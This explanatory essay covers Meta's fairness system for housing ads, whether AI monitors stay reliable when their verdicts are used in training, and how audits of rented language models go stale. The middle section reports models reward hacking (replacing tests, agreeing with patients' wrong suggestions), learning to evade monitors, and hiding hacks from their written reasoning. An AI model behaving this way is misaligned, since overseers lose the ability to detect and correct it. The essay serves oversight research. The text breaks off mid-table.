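Advocates of fairness penalties expect people to be better off when a system keeps a fairness metric within an agreed threshold. Critics reply that a company can meet the threshold while the people it was supposed to protect gain little or nothing. Meta's Variance Reduction System, which influences who sees housing ads on Facebook and Instagram, is a good test case because it has a reward signal designed for fairness, thresholds agreed with the US government, and an outside reviewer. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system independently by running the same ads with and without it.

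The system came out of a June 2022 lawsuit in which the US government accused Meta of violating the Fair Housing Act, partly because its algorithms used characteristics such as race and sex to choose who saw housing ads. According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the court approved a settlement six days later. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act, and agreed to build the system to reduce the disparities.

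### Comparing eligible and delivered shares

An impression is one showing of an ad. For each housing ad, the system compares two breakdowns of impressions by group. The first covers everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting criteria, such as people who live near an apartment building. A group's eligible share is its share of the recent impressions that these users received. The second breakdown covers the ad itself, and a group's delivered share is its share of that ad's impressions. Meta's engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, measure the gap with the formula

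variance = ½ × Σ |delivered share − eligible share|

where the sum runs over all groups. This is not the variance used in statistics. It is the smallest share of the ad's impressions that would have to go to a different group to make the two breakdowns match. The following hypothetical ad has a variance of 8%.

| | Eligible share | Delivered share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 68% | 8 points |
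| Black | 12% | 6% | 6 points |
| Hispanic | 18% | 16% | 2 points |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

This ad would pass the main threshold in Meta's settlement, a variance of 10%, even though Black users received only half their eligible share. The formula gives little weight to a small group's loss. An ad could leave out everyone in the "Other" group and still pass, as long as every remaining group received at least its eligible share.

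The eligible shares depend on how many impressions each user received in the previous 30 days, and sources differ on which impressions count. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first report by the consulting firm that reviews Meta's compliance, says that only housing ads count, while Imana and colleagues say that all ads do.

Suppose equal numbers of men and women fit an ad's targeting criteria, but over the past month each man saw six housing ads and each woman saw four. If the baseline counts only housing ads, women's eligible share is 40%, and an ad that gives them 40% of its impressions has a variance of zero. If delivery then drifted slowly against women, the baseline would move with it, much as a moving reference window does, and the variance could stay close to zero.

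### Estimated race and privacy noise

Users can report their sex, but Meta does not record their race, so it estimates race from surname and postcode using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method from the RAND Corporation. The method starts with the racial mix of Americans who have the user's surname, then adjusts it for where the user lives. Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are White. If the user's postcode contains 0.03% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its White residents, the probability that the user is Black is 75%.

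Meta assigns a user to a racial group if the estimated probability that they belong to it is above 50%, and leaves everyone else out of the race figures. Guidehouse tested this cut-off on artificial data without privacy noise. With a cut-off of 50%, 96.0% of the artificial ads had a variance of 10% or less, compared with 59.5% with a cut-off of 60%. Guidehouse accepted Meta's choice because the usual range is 50% to 60%, but measured compliance can depend heavily on the choice within that range. Real ads may be less sensitive to the cut-off, since the artificial data distributed impressions at random. Wrong race estimates can also hide part of a real gap.

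Meta then adds random noise to each group's count of impressions, which makes it harder to infer a person's estimated race from the totals. This technique is called differential privacy. Timmaraju and colleagues give a version in which the noise has a standard deviation of

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy and more noise. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 10 impressions. The system adds new noise to every batch of impressions, so the total noise grows with the square root of the number of batches. With batches of 100, the total noise would be about 31 impressions (3 percentage points) for an ad with 1,000 impressions and about 1 percentage point for an ad with 10,000.

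Meta's actual settings are hard to establish. Imana and colleagues say that Meta disclosed neither ε nor the batch size, even to the reviewer, but a later Guidehouse report says that Meta's agreement with the government defines the settings.

In Guidehouse's test, the noise cut the share of artificial ads within the 10% threshold from 96.0% to 85.3%. One ad's measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs, although its impressions never changed. On average, the noise probably makes Meta's compliance look worse than it is. It also makes a high measured variance for a single ad weak evidence of unfair delivery.

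### The controller and the bid multiplier

When a user is about to reach a space for an ad, Meta runs an auction between the ads that could fill it. The Variance Reduction System changes a housing ad's chance of winning by applying a multiplier to its bid:

total bid = advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality bid

The quality bid reflects how the ad affects the user's experience. If the advertiser bids 4 and the quality bid is 2, the ad's total is 6 and it loses to a rival with a total of 7. Multiplying the advertiser's bid by 1.5 raises the ad's total to 8, and it wins.

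A controller, a neural network that Meta trained with reinforcement learning, decides when to raise the bid. It receives a numerical summary of the user, learned from clicks on ads, and the direction of each group's current gap, but not the user's own sex or race. Its reward arrives at the end of each batch of impressions:

R = −Σ (new impressions for group i) × sign(vᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the group's delivered share minus its eligible share at the start of the batch. Its sign is −1 for a group with too few impressions and +1 for a group with too many. Suppose women have too few. If 60 of the next 100 impressions go to women and 40 to men, the reward is 60 − 40 = 20. If 40 go to women and 60 to men, it is −20.

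Unlike the penalised reward described earlier, this formula has no threshold or penalty weight. The controller's reward covers only fairness, and the size of the multiplier limits how far the controller can change the result of an auction. The reward does not depend on the size of the gap, what the advertiser pays or how many different people see the ad, so showing an ad to one woman 60 times earns as much as showing it to 60 women.

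The reward covers a whole batch, so the network estimates how much each viewer contributed, and training adjusts these estimates until they add up to the batch's reward. In effect, the network learns which users probably belong to a group with too few impressions. Sex and race have separate controllers, and the system raises a bid only if both controllers output an increase.

Timmaraju and colleagues used past auctions to set the multiplier so that raising a bid moves the ad to the top about 40% of the time. They also tried a version that lowers the bid whenever the controllers do not raise it, which moves the ad to the bottom about 85% of the time. In a two-week A/B test, raising bids alone reduced the share of housing ads over the 10% threshold by 54% for sex and 30% for race. Both raising and lowering bids reduced it by 76% and 54%.

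The more successful version can close a gap by withholding an ad from the group that sees it more. According to Imana and colleagues, the deployed system can adjust bids in both directions.

### Targets and outside reviews

In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets, rising in three steps, for the share of housing ads that had to stay within the variance thresholds. By the end of 2023, 91.7% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to have a variance of at most 10% by sex, and 81.0% had to meet the same threshold by estimated race. For a 5% threshold, the targets were 84.5% and 61.0%. Targets for ads with at least 300 impressions were slightly lower. The terms did not limit how far the remaining ads could exceed the thresholds.

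Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid for its work, with the Justice Department's consent. The table shows the share of ads with more than 1,000 impressions that met the 10% threshold. The figures come from Guidehouse's reports of June and October 2023 and March, June and October 2024.

| Period | Sex: target | Sex: achieved | Race: target | Race: achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2023 | 82.6% | 89.7% | 72.2% | 77.2% |
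| May–August 2023 | 87.2% | 94.5% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| September–December 2023 | 91.7% | 94.8% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| January–April 2024 | 91.7% | 95.5% | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| May–August 2024 | 91.7% | 95.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |

Meta met every target. The figure for sex improved quickly and then levelled off, while the figure for race rose in every period. The share of ads within the 5% threshold by race also rose in every period, from 56.7% to 68.8%. The periods are not exactly comparable, because the 2023 figures cover only ads that started and finished within the same period, while for 2024 Meta planned to include ads that had started earlier. The reports have no control group, so they do not show how many ads would have met the thresholds without the system.

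For each reporting period, Guidehouse received each ad's impressions by group, recalculated the variance, and counted the ads within each threshold. Its results matched Meta's exactly in all five reports. Guidehouse also checked Meta's race estimates and sampling on artificial data. This work led Meta to discover that its software was drawing fewer eligible users per sample than requested. In late 2023, about 10% of samples contained less than three-quarters of the requested users. Meta replaced the software in January 2024, and Guidehouse calculated that the fault was too small to change its verdict.

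Guidehouse could not see data on individual users and had no independent way to check the impression counts that Meta supplied. Imana and colleagues note that Guidehouse ran no ads of its own and received no information on costs. The data also counted impressions rather than people. Guidehouse's reviews are good evidence that Meta calculated the agreed metric correctly, but they could not show whether more people in the underserved groups saw housing ads.

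In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that court oversight of its settlement with Meta would last until June 27, 2026. There appears to be no public record of how the oversight ended or whether the parties extended it. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists no report after the fifth, which Guidehouse revised in December 2024. Its progress-report page, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination*, still had a January 2025 date a year later. Under the original schedule, five more reporting periods were due to end before the oversight did. Unless the parties extended the settlement, Meta no longer has to meet the targets.

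### A test with paired campaigns

Imana and colleagues switched the system on from outside by declaring an ad as housing, and kept it off by leaving the ad undeclared. They used ads for other things, including a hair product, golf and two universities, because Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, so they could not have kept the system off for those.

Each pair of campaigns ran the same ad for 24 hours, with a budget of $20 per version. The two versions went to separate audiences so that they would not compete. Each audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Meta does not report viewers' race, so the researchers chose Black voters from some parts of the state and White voters from others, then inferred race from location. Six ads, two characteristics (sex and race) and three repetitions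 gave 36 pairs.

The system met the settlement's requirements. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system, but with it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Even without the system, variance by sex was below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs.

This comparison is partly circular. The researchers could not see the eligible shares, so they substituted the average delivered shares of the ads with the system on, which assumes that the system hits its baseline on average. A large error is unlikely, however, because they separately estimated that 43% of the voters whom Meta matched to accounts were Black, close to the 42% they had used as the eligible share.

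Along with the improvement, the system reduced the number of people reached by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by an average of 12.0%. A likely reason is that the system wins some auctions against stronger rivals and gives up others that would have been cheap. The campaigns were small and ran in one state, and the two versions may have faced different competition, so the figures may not apply to a large housing campaign.

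Meta has also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but has not published targets for them. When the researchers declared the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, 55% to 60% of its impressions went to Black users. Variance stayed above 10%. The share was 60% to 65% without the system and 43% to 44% when they declared the ad as housing. This result comes from only one ad, but it suggests that where no agreement binds Meta, the system's effect depends heavily on the settings Meta chooses.

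### How an ad can comply without reaching more people

Imana and colleagues identify three gaps in the settlement's terms. First, the terms count impressions instead of people. If an ad reaches 100 men once each and one woman 100 times, each sex has 100 impressions, so the variance is zero against an equal baseline. This example may be extreme, but the controller earns no more reward for reaching new viewers than for showing the ad again to the same ones.

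Second, every ad above the minimum size counts equally toward the target, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million, so Meta could comply while leaving its largest campaigns uncorrected. To estimate the effect, the researchers used about 33,000 political ads as a stand-in for housing ads. The target for race allows 19% of ads to exceed the 10% threshold. These ads would account for 78.9% of all impressions if they were the largest 19%, compared with 19% if they were chosen at random.

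The researchers have no evidence that Meta favours small ads in this way. But Guidehouse received impression counts for each ad, so it could have reported compliance by ad size. The researchers recommend this check and separate targets for large and small campaigns.

Third, the terms allow levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Suppose equal numbers of men and women are eligible for an ad, and 600 men and 400 women each see it once. The variance is 10%. If only 400 men see it, the variance falls to zero, but no more women see it.

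The hair-product ad showed that this can happen. In four of its six pairs, both groups saw less of the ad with the system on. In a fifth, one group lost a large part of its exposure and the other had no matching gain. Six pairs are too few to estimate how common levelling down is, but the settlement does not prevent it.

The system also does not protect against discrimination based on combinations of race and sex, as Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for the non-profit Upturn based on the same research. Suppose Black men, Black women, White men and White women each make up a quarter of the eligible audience. An ad that goes half to Black women and half to White men has no variance by race or sex, yet it excludes every Black man and White woman.

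### Splitting the budget

Making the audience fairer might unavoidably reduce reach. To test this, Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler method than Meta's system. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and compared the combined results with those of one $20 campaign that used Meta's system. They used the same six ads and again made 36 comparisons.

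Splitting the budget reached more people in each group in the great majority of comparisons, and at a lower cost per person. The paper shows these results in charts without averages, but the USC Information Sciences Institute's *Research Outputs from External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts* offers the underlying data. The experiment is good evidence that much of the lost reach comes from Meta's design rather than from fairness itself.

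It is weaker evidence that splitting would satisfy the settlement. The researchers planned to compare variance as well, but the paper reports only reach and cost. They also warn that equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions. If showing an ad 1,000 times costs $5 for one group and $10 for another, equal budgets give the first group two-thirds of the impressions.

Housing advertisers could not use the method themselves, because the settlement bars Meta from letting them target by race or sex. Meta would have to divide the budget internally using its estimates of race. Advertisers would find this easier to understand than a hidden multiplier, but it would also use race more openly. That may be a legal risk now that the Justice Department treats attempts to change a racial balance as intentional discrimination.

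### The case for the system

Timmaraju and colleagues define a result as fair when a group's share of an ad's impressions does not differ significantly from its share of the eligible audience. They defend this baseline on the grounds that Meta already restricts how housing advertisers can target people, and that its ranking algorithms do not determine who is eligible. Targeting also still reflects what advertisers want, so the ads should remain reasonably relevant. The goal resembles equal opportunity if meeting the targeting criteria counts as being qualified to see an ad, or equal selection rates if the criteria are only a rough guide to who might be interested.

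The engineers also argue that the system achieves this without using an individual's race or sex to set a bid. They describe it as the first large-scale system in online advertising to pursue fairness for several protected characteristics. The reviews and the paired campaigns both support the claim that variance is low when the system is on.

The Justice Department called the 2023 agreement a "pivotal step" in holding Meta accountable for unlawful algorithmic bias. It valued the combination of public targets, regular reviews and court supervision, and expected the system to substantially reduce variance, the difference between the eligible and actual audiences. The department saw discriminatory ad delivery as the harm, so it considered reducing that difference a remedy in itself.

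This view also partly answers the levelling-down objection. Homes are scarce, so a person's chance of getting one depends on how many others apply. In the example with 600 men and 400 women, if the ad is for one apartment and everyone who sees it is equally likely to get it, the chance that it goes to a woman is 40%. When the number of men falls to 400, that chance rises to 50%, although no more women have seen the ad. The answer is much weaker for university courses or loans, where one more successful applicant does not necessarily displace another. It also does not help if the ad merely reaches the same women more often.

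### Measuring access

Meta probably already has the data to answer part of the question. Its A/B test compared ads with and without the system, but Timmaraju and colleagues reported only the fall in the share of ads over the threshold. Meta could also publish how many different people the ads reached in each group and what it cost to reach them, with both figures broken down by campaign size. The system improved Black users' exposure if more of them saw housing ads for the same spending. If only their share of the audience rose, any benefit would depend on how scarce the homes were.

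Exposure is still a proxy for access to housing. A fuller test would count how many people in each group contact a landlord, apply for a home and get one. It could compare the present system with a version that also rewards reaching new people, so nobody would lose the existing protection. Meta should randomly assign whole cities to each version, because people in the same city compete for the same homes.

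Only Meta could easily run such a test. Suppose one eligible Black user in 1,000 contacts a landlord through an ad each month. Detecting a 10% increase with 80% probability would take at least 1.6 million eligible Black users under each version, and probably more because outcomes for people in the same city are not independent. Meta has about 200 million daily users in the United States and Canada, whereas an outside researcher running $20 campaigns reaches too few people to produce a useful number of enquiries. An outside auditor should choose the outcome measures in advance and check a random sample of the recorded outcomes with landlords and applicants, because otherwise only Meta could verify the number of enquiries.

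## Whether a monitor still works once its verdict is used in training

When a monitor flags a shortcut or an unfair decision, it can alert staff, and its verdict can also be used to lower the system's reward. Advocates of penalties favor lowering the reward because a report changes nothing until someone acts on it. Critics expect a system trained against a monitor to learn to satisfy the monitor without behaving well, so that staff can no longer rely on its alerts. The discussion in *can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* includes a strict version of the critics' rule, that developers should never train on the signal that shows when a model is misbehaving.

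### Two ways to lower a penalty

Suppose a coding agent takes a forbidden shortcut on 20% of tasks and a monitor catches 80% of the shortcuts, so it flags 16% of tasks. The developer adds a penalty for each flag, and after more training the monitor flags only 4% of tasks. This could be because the agent now takes shortcuts on only 5% of tasks and the monitor still catches 80% of them, or because the agent still takes shortcuts on 20% of tasks and the monitor now catches only 20% of them.

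Halving the number of shortcuts an agent takes reduces the penalty as much as halving the monitor's detection rate. But taking fewer shortcuts also gives up the extra reward they earned, so training can favour conduct that the monitor misses. This can happen without the agent intending it, because training reinforces outputs that scored well, including some that did so because the monitor made a mistake.

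Updating the monitor may not help. Wang and colleagues argue that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they often end up with the same blind spots.

Fairness penalties have a similar weakness if the software has to guess people's groups. Suppose a lender's software labels 1,000 applicants as group B, but 200 of them belong to group A. Approving 100 more of those 200 would raise the labelled group's approval rate by 10 percentage points and could reduce the penalty, without helping anyone in group B.

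### Google's accidental penalty

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this text for signs of reward hacking. Google avoids penalising its models for what they write in their reasoning. But Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which the company accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's reasoning.

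*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

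A dashboard that counted the terms would have shown a large improvement. If hacks increased in proportion to the solution features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. By this rough estimate, silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80.

In a comparable run where the reward did not take the reasoning as input, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions, though it comes from a single comparison.

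The incident was also a failure to audit which text the training software passed to the reward function. A rule against penalising reasoning has no effect if the software passes the reasoning along anyway. A chart of average reward would not reveal this mistake, but an auditor could test for it directly by keeping each final answer fixed, replacing the reasoning with a version that openly discusses a shortcut, and comparing the scores. A consistent difference would show that the reasoning affects the reward. Developers could repeat this test whenever they changed the training software.

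### Penalties and screening on three tasks

In a much broader experiment published in November 2026, Wong, Engels and Nanda trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on three tasks with known loopholes (*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*).

| Task | Intended behaviour | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | Write code that passes the tests | Replace the tests |
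| Medical questions | Give the same advice as a physician | Earn half the reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion |
| Short biographies | Be detailed, accurate and well written | Add detail at the expense of accuracy |

The experiments tested two kinds of monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, trained on data from other tasks. The other was a judge, a larger language model that read the answers and had instructions describing reward hacking only in general terms. Qwen3-4B did not write out any reasoning, so the experiments did not test penalties like Google's.

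The researchers compared three interventions. A progressive penalty grows with the monitor's score, a thresholded penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each flagged answer, and screening removes flagged answers from training. They repeated each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. On the programming task, they counted a run as hacking if hacked answers outnumbered correct ones or if the model's success rate fell below half its starting level.

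Without a monitor, every run on the standard programming problems ended in hacking. With a simple penalty from either monitor, most runs still ended in hacking. The model also ended up worse at programming than one trained without the loophole.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked once its verdict was used in training. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by flipping some of the true labels at random. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real ones that were initially at least as accurate. A real monitor's errors have patterns that the model can learn, while random errors do not.

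A successful hack earned 3.5 points, and a flag subtracted 3. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, a hack earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and averaged about 1.25 points after false alarms, more than a hack. If the monitor flags 5% of honest attempts, hacking earns more on average once the monitor catches fewer than 70% of hacks. A monitor can start well above 70% and fall below it during training.

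### When an intervention helped

The penalty had to be strong enough to outweigh the reward from hacking, but stronger penalties made the model more likely to learn to evade the monitor. With a progressive penalty weighted twice as heavily as the reward for correct code, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

Screening worked better with probes than with judges, where it had no advantage over a penalty. With probes, it prevented the model's internal activations from shifting in ways that lowered the probe's score, although the model could still exploit errors the probe had from the start.

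Four judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less of it during training. The model solved 19.4% of problems after training with GLM 5.1, a more capable judge, compared with 12.7% after training with the original judge. Letting the judges reason before giving a verdict improved one and made another worse.

Training a probe on examples of the actual hack, taken from three unmonitored runs, also suppressed hacking. When the researchers repeated those runs with the new probe, the model's activations did not shift to evade it. In seven new runs the activations did shift, although hacking remained suppressed, so low hacking rates did not guarantee that the probe was still reliable. Repeating whole runs would also be too expensive for most developers.

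Easier problems reduced hacking by giving the model more chances to earn reward by solving them. Without a monitor, 60% of runs on an easier set of problems ended in hacking, compared with 100% on the standard set. With ten runs on each set, a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the comparison is weak by itself. But hacking also started about 70 steps later on the easier problems, which is stronger evidence.

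The researchers then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They lowered the monitors' alarm thresholds to catch more hacks, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used either a more capable judge or screening with a probe. The table shows the change in the hacking rate compared with no monitor.

| Task and monitor | Simple intervention | Improved intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, probe | No reduction | Down 22.4 points |
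| Medical questions, judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | Down 86.2 points |

The improved judges worked well on both tasks, and the one for medical questions did not reduce the model's performance. The biography probe was much weaker. It caught 68% of hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged while the model was learning.

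These results show that a monitor can remain useful when its verdict affects the reward. However, the experiments covered only one small model, and the researchers knew the loopholes and could check the true labels. A company that did not know the loophole would find it harder to tell whether its changes had worked.

### The case for using monitors in training

Leaving a monitor out of training also has a drawback. On the standard programming problems, if the monitor had only alerted staff, they would still have had ten models that hacked. They would then have had to change the reward, and basing that change on the monitor's findings would have brought those findings into training anyway. Cursor successfully changed its reward this way when it began counting Composer's broken tool calls as failures.

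The distinction between a monitor and a reward is also less clear than the strict rule suggests. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many measures that correlate with good conduct. Developers have to choose which measures to train on and which to reserve for checking the result.

Even an imperfect monitor can improve behavior if it makes honest work more rewarding than cheating and its errors are hard to exploit. More capable judges may make this easier. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that detecting misalignment would let researchers study ways to remove it, possibly by training against the detector, which would be more useful if the detector were more robust.

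Some earlier evidence supports this view. The background section of *hacktrace* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which a probe penalty nearly eliminated reward hacking. That comparison appears to be an earlier benchmark by Wong and colleagues, who later got much less favourable results with simple probe penalties.

Some fairness penalties are more likely to keep working when used in training. If a lender knows each applicant's group, software can count approvals exactly, so the policy cannot reduce the measured gap in approval rates without changing real decisions. That gap may still be a poor proxy for the harm, as Meta's advertising system showed.

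### Keeping one measure out of training

A compromise is to train on some monitors and keep at least one measure out of the reward. In the example where flags fell from 16% to 4%, people could examine 500 random tasks without using their findings in training. They would find about 25 shortcuts if the agent's behaviour had improved and about 100 if only the monitor had got worse. The PRIME score was also not part of the reward, and it stayed high after a corrected reward had nearly stopped the visible hacking.

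The reserved measure should differ in kind from the monitor used in training. Wong and colleagues took answers from three runs trained against one judge and had three other judges assess them. The original judge's accuracy had fallen by 43%, and the others' had fallen by 30% to 34%, although training had never used them. Accuracy might have fallen less with stronger judges or better instructions, but a second automated judge is not an independent check by default.

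A model's written reasoning is an obvious signal to reserve for monitoring, but it may become less informative even if it is never used in the reward. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better pretraining improves models' ability to reason without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI expects models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

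A model's reasoning can also fail to reveal unfair decisions. *Do models say what they learn?* describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on loan applications with simple biases, such as approving every Canadian. The model learned to decide entirely by attributes such as nationality or gender but rarely mentioned them in its reasoning. A lender would have to compare the model's decisions across groups to find the bias.

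True outcomes from a random sample are a better held-out check because they do not depend on what a model writes. But random audits cost money and take time, and holding out their results means not training on what may be the best available signal.

The developer also needs a plan for models that fail the reserved check. They could discard the model and train another, which avoids putting the result directly into the reward but requires a full training run for each attempt. Suppose the check passes every sound model and 10% of faulty ones. If half of all runs produce a faulty model, the first model to pass has a 9% chance of being faulty. If 90% do, that chance is 47%, and the developer needs about five runs on average to get a pass. Adjusting the training after each failure could reduce the number of faulty models, but it would also gradually turn the reserved check into a training target.

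### An experiment with known faults

A decisive experiment would again need planted faults, to measure what share of faults the monitor catches. As *calibrating alignment evals* points out, a flag rate means little without that figure. If a monitor with no false alarms flags 3% of cases and catches 60% of faults, the true fault rate is 5%. If it catches 99% of faults, the true rate is about 3%.

Researchers could train many copies of a model on tasks with planted loopholes and randomly assign each copy to one of four conditions: no monitor, a monitor that only alerts staff, screening, or a penalty. One task should involve decisions about people, with the penalty calculated without access to the true group labels. Staff in the alert-only condition would be free to change the reward, because the method's supporters expect them to.

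Throughout training, the researchers would track the true fault rate, honest performance, and the share of faults caught by both the training monitor and several reserved measures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, which could help them determine whether the penalty or something else had changed the model's behavior.

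The experiment would need about 40 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of hacking runs from 50% to 20%. This is feasible for small models but probably not for the largest, so the researchers should repeat the experiment at several sizes to see whether the results change with scale.

If penalties reduced the true fault rate and the measures kept out of training still caught as large a share of the remaining faults, developers would have good reason to use monitors in training. If penalties reduced flags but not faults, monitors should only alert staff. If faults became rarer but harder to find, the choice would be hardest, because it would depend on how much damage a hidden fault could do.

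## How long an audit stays true and who can repeat it

A company that screens job applicants or borrowers with a language model often rents the model from a provider. If the company commissions a fairness audit in January, the provider can still change the model in February. Relying on a yearly audit means assuming that the system will stay much the same until the next one, and critics argue that the results may soon apply to a model no longer in use.

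### The same audit over 13 months

Facchini (2026) tested the assumption in *Auditing a Moving Target* by repeating one audit three times. In a simulated investment fund, a language model read a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in their university and in their gender and origin, which their names signalled. Half had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the others the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology.

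These features gave 216 founder profiles, and each model judged every profile 25 times per pitch. The first round, in September 2025, covered one model each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. The second round came a year later and the third five weeks after that. The later rounds added newer models, including one from Anthropic, and the third used six pitches instead of one. The study took 248,400 calls in total.

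By the second round, Google and Mistral had retired their original models. Together AI, the platform Facchini had used to access DeepSeek's model, had withdrawn it. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name.

GPT-4.1 no longer gave the same results, although the prompts were byte-for-byte identical. The average advantage for founders from elite universities fell from €16,950 to €12,966, or from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. The advantage of French names over White American ones, previously 0.30 standard deviations, disappeared. The penalty relative to American universities shrank by 60% for Chinese universities and 79% for British ones.

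The evidence for an overall change is stronger than the evidence for any one of these figures. Each run of 5,400 answers involved only 36 founder names, so Facchini also tested whether the changes would probably hold for other names. A joint test of nine effects found a difference (p = 0.005), but no single effect was significant after correction for multiple tests. When Facchini repeated the audit five weeks later, no effect had detectably changed, which suggests that the one-year difference was more than ordinary noise. However, a single repetition is not much to estimate noise from.

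The next table compares the originals with their successors. The advantage is how much more investment a founder from an elite university receives on average, with rejections counted as zero.

| Provider | Advantage in the original | Advantage in the successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 |

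Only DeepSeek's change remained significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. Facchini measured the two OpenAI models on the same day but the models in each of the other pairs a year apart, so time may explain part of the differences in those pairs.

The preference also took a different form in DeepSeek's new model. Among founders who received money, the advantage fell from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in the chance of receiving any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who repeated only the first measurement would have reported a large improvement. For Mistral, the result depends on the unit of measurement. The advantage hardly changed in euros but rose from 0.23 to 0.51 in standard deviations, because the new model's investments varied much less.

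The direction of the preference was far more stable than its size. Elite universities had an advantage in all 16 runs of the original pitch and in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch in the third round. Facchini uses this advantage only to test how long an audit result lasts, and does not claim that the advantage is unfair, since education might predict success.

Facchini therefore proposes auditing a whole class of models, because a bias they share will outlast any one of them. A fund would have learned from such an audit to expect the preference from almost any model, but not that the preference was about to more than double in DeepSeek.

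### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways in which a rented model can change. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, such as the hardware, the safety filters or the default settings. In July 2026, Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model with the same weights but a new safety filter. In product drift, the provider retires or replaces the model. On October 8, 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in a changelog, but customers could keep using the old name.

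Facchini could not tell from the outputs whether GPT-4.1 changed because of version drift or because OpenAI silently substituted another model. The records from 2025 do not include the model name that the server reported.

Facchini also examined what the companies promise in their public documents.

| Company | Stated notice before retiring a generally available model | Notice given for the model in the study |
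|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Still in service |
| Google | None stated | About 3.5 months |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Not known |

All of these periods are shorter than the year that a customer might rely on an audit. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for halving the period for GPT-4.1. The notice periods appear in documentation that the companies can edit, and none of the public contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. Large customers may have negotiated better terms. Facchini was the only person who classified the documents, with help from a language model, so some details may be open to dispute.

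Notice of retirement also doesn't cover version drift, and providers rarely say when it happens. Customers can look for it themselves. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and some providers reveal the logarithms of these probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that tracking these logarithms can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. It adds that third parties don't monitor most commercial models because older detection methods cost too much. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that change-detection methods aim to react to any change, however small, so they have to allow for random differences between machines. They show only that something has changed, so someone still has to repeat the fairness test to find out whether the change matters.

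### What outsiders can learn about a reward

Facchini could at least measure the behaviour in question, but an outsider auditing a reward signal cannot see the reward model, its version or its weight in the total. Suppose a chatbot's reward is 0.6 times a helpfulness score plus 0.4 times a predicted user rating. A flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a plain one on helpfulness and 1 point higher on the user rating. Its total is 0.2 lower, so training favours the plain answer. Any of the following changes would put the flattering answer 0.2 ahead.

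| Change | New difference in total reward |
|---|---|
| The developer swaps the two weights | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 |
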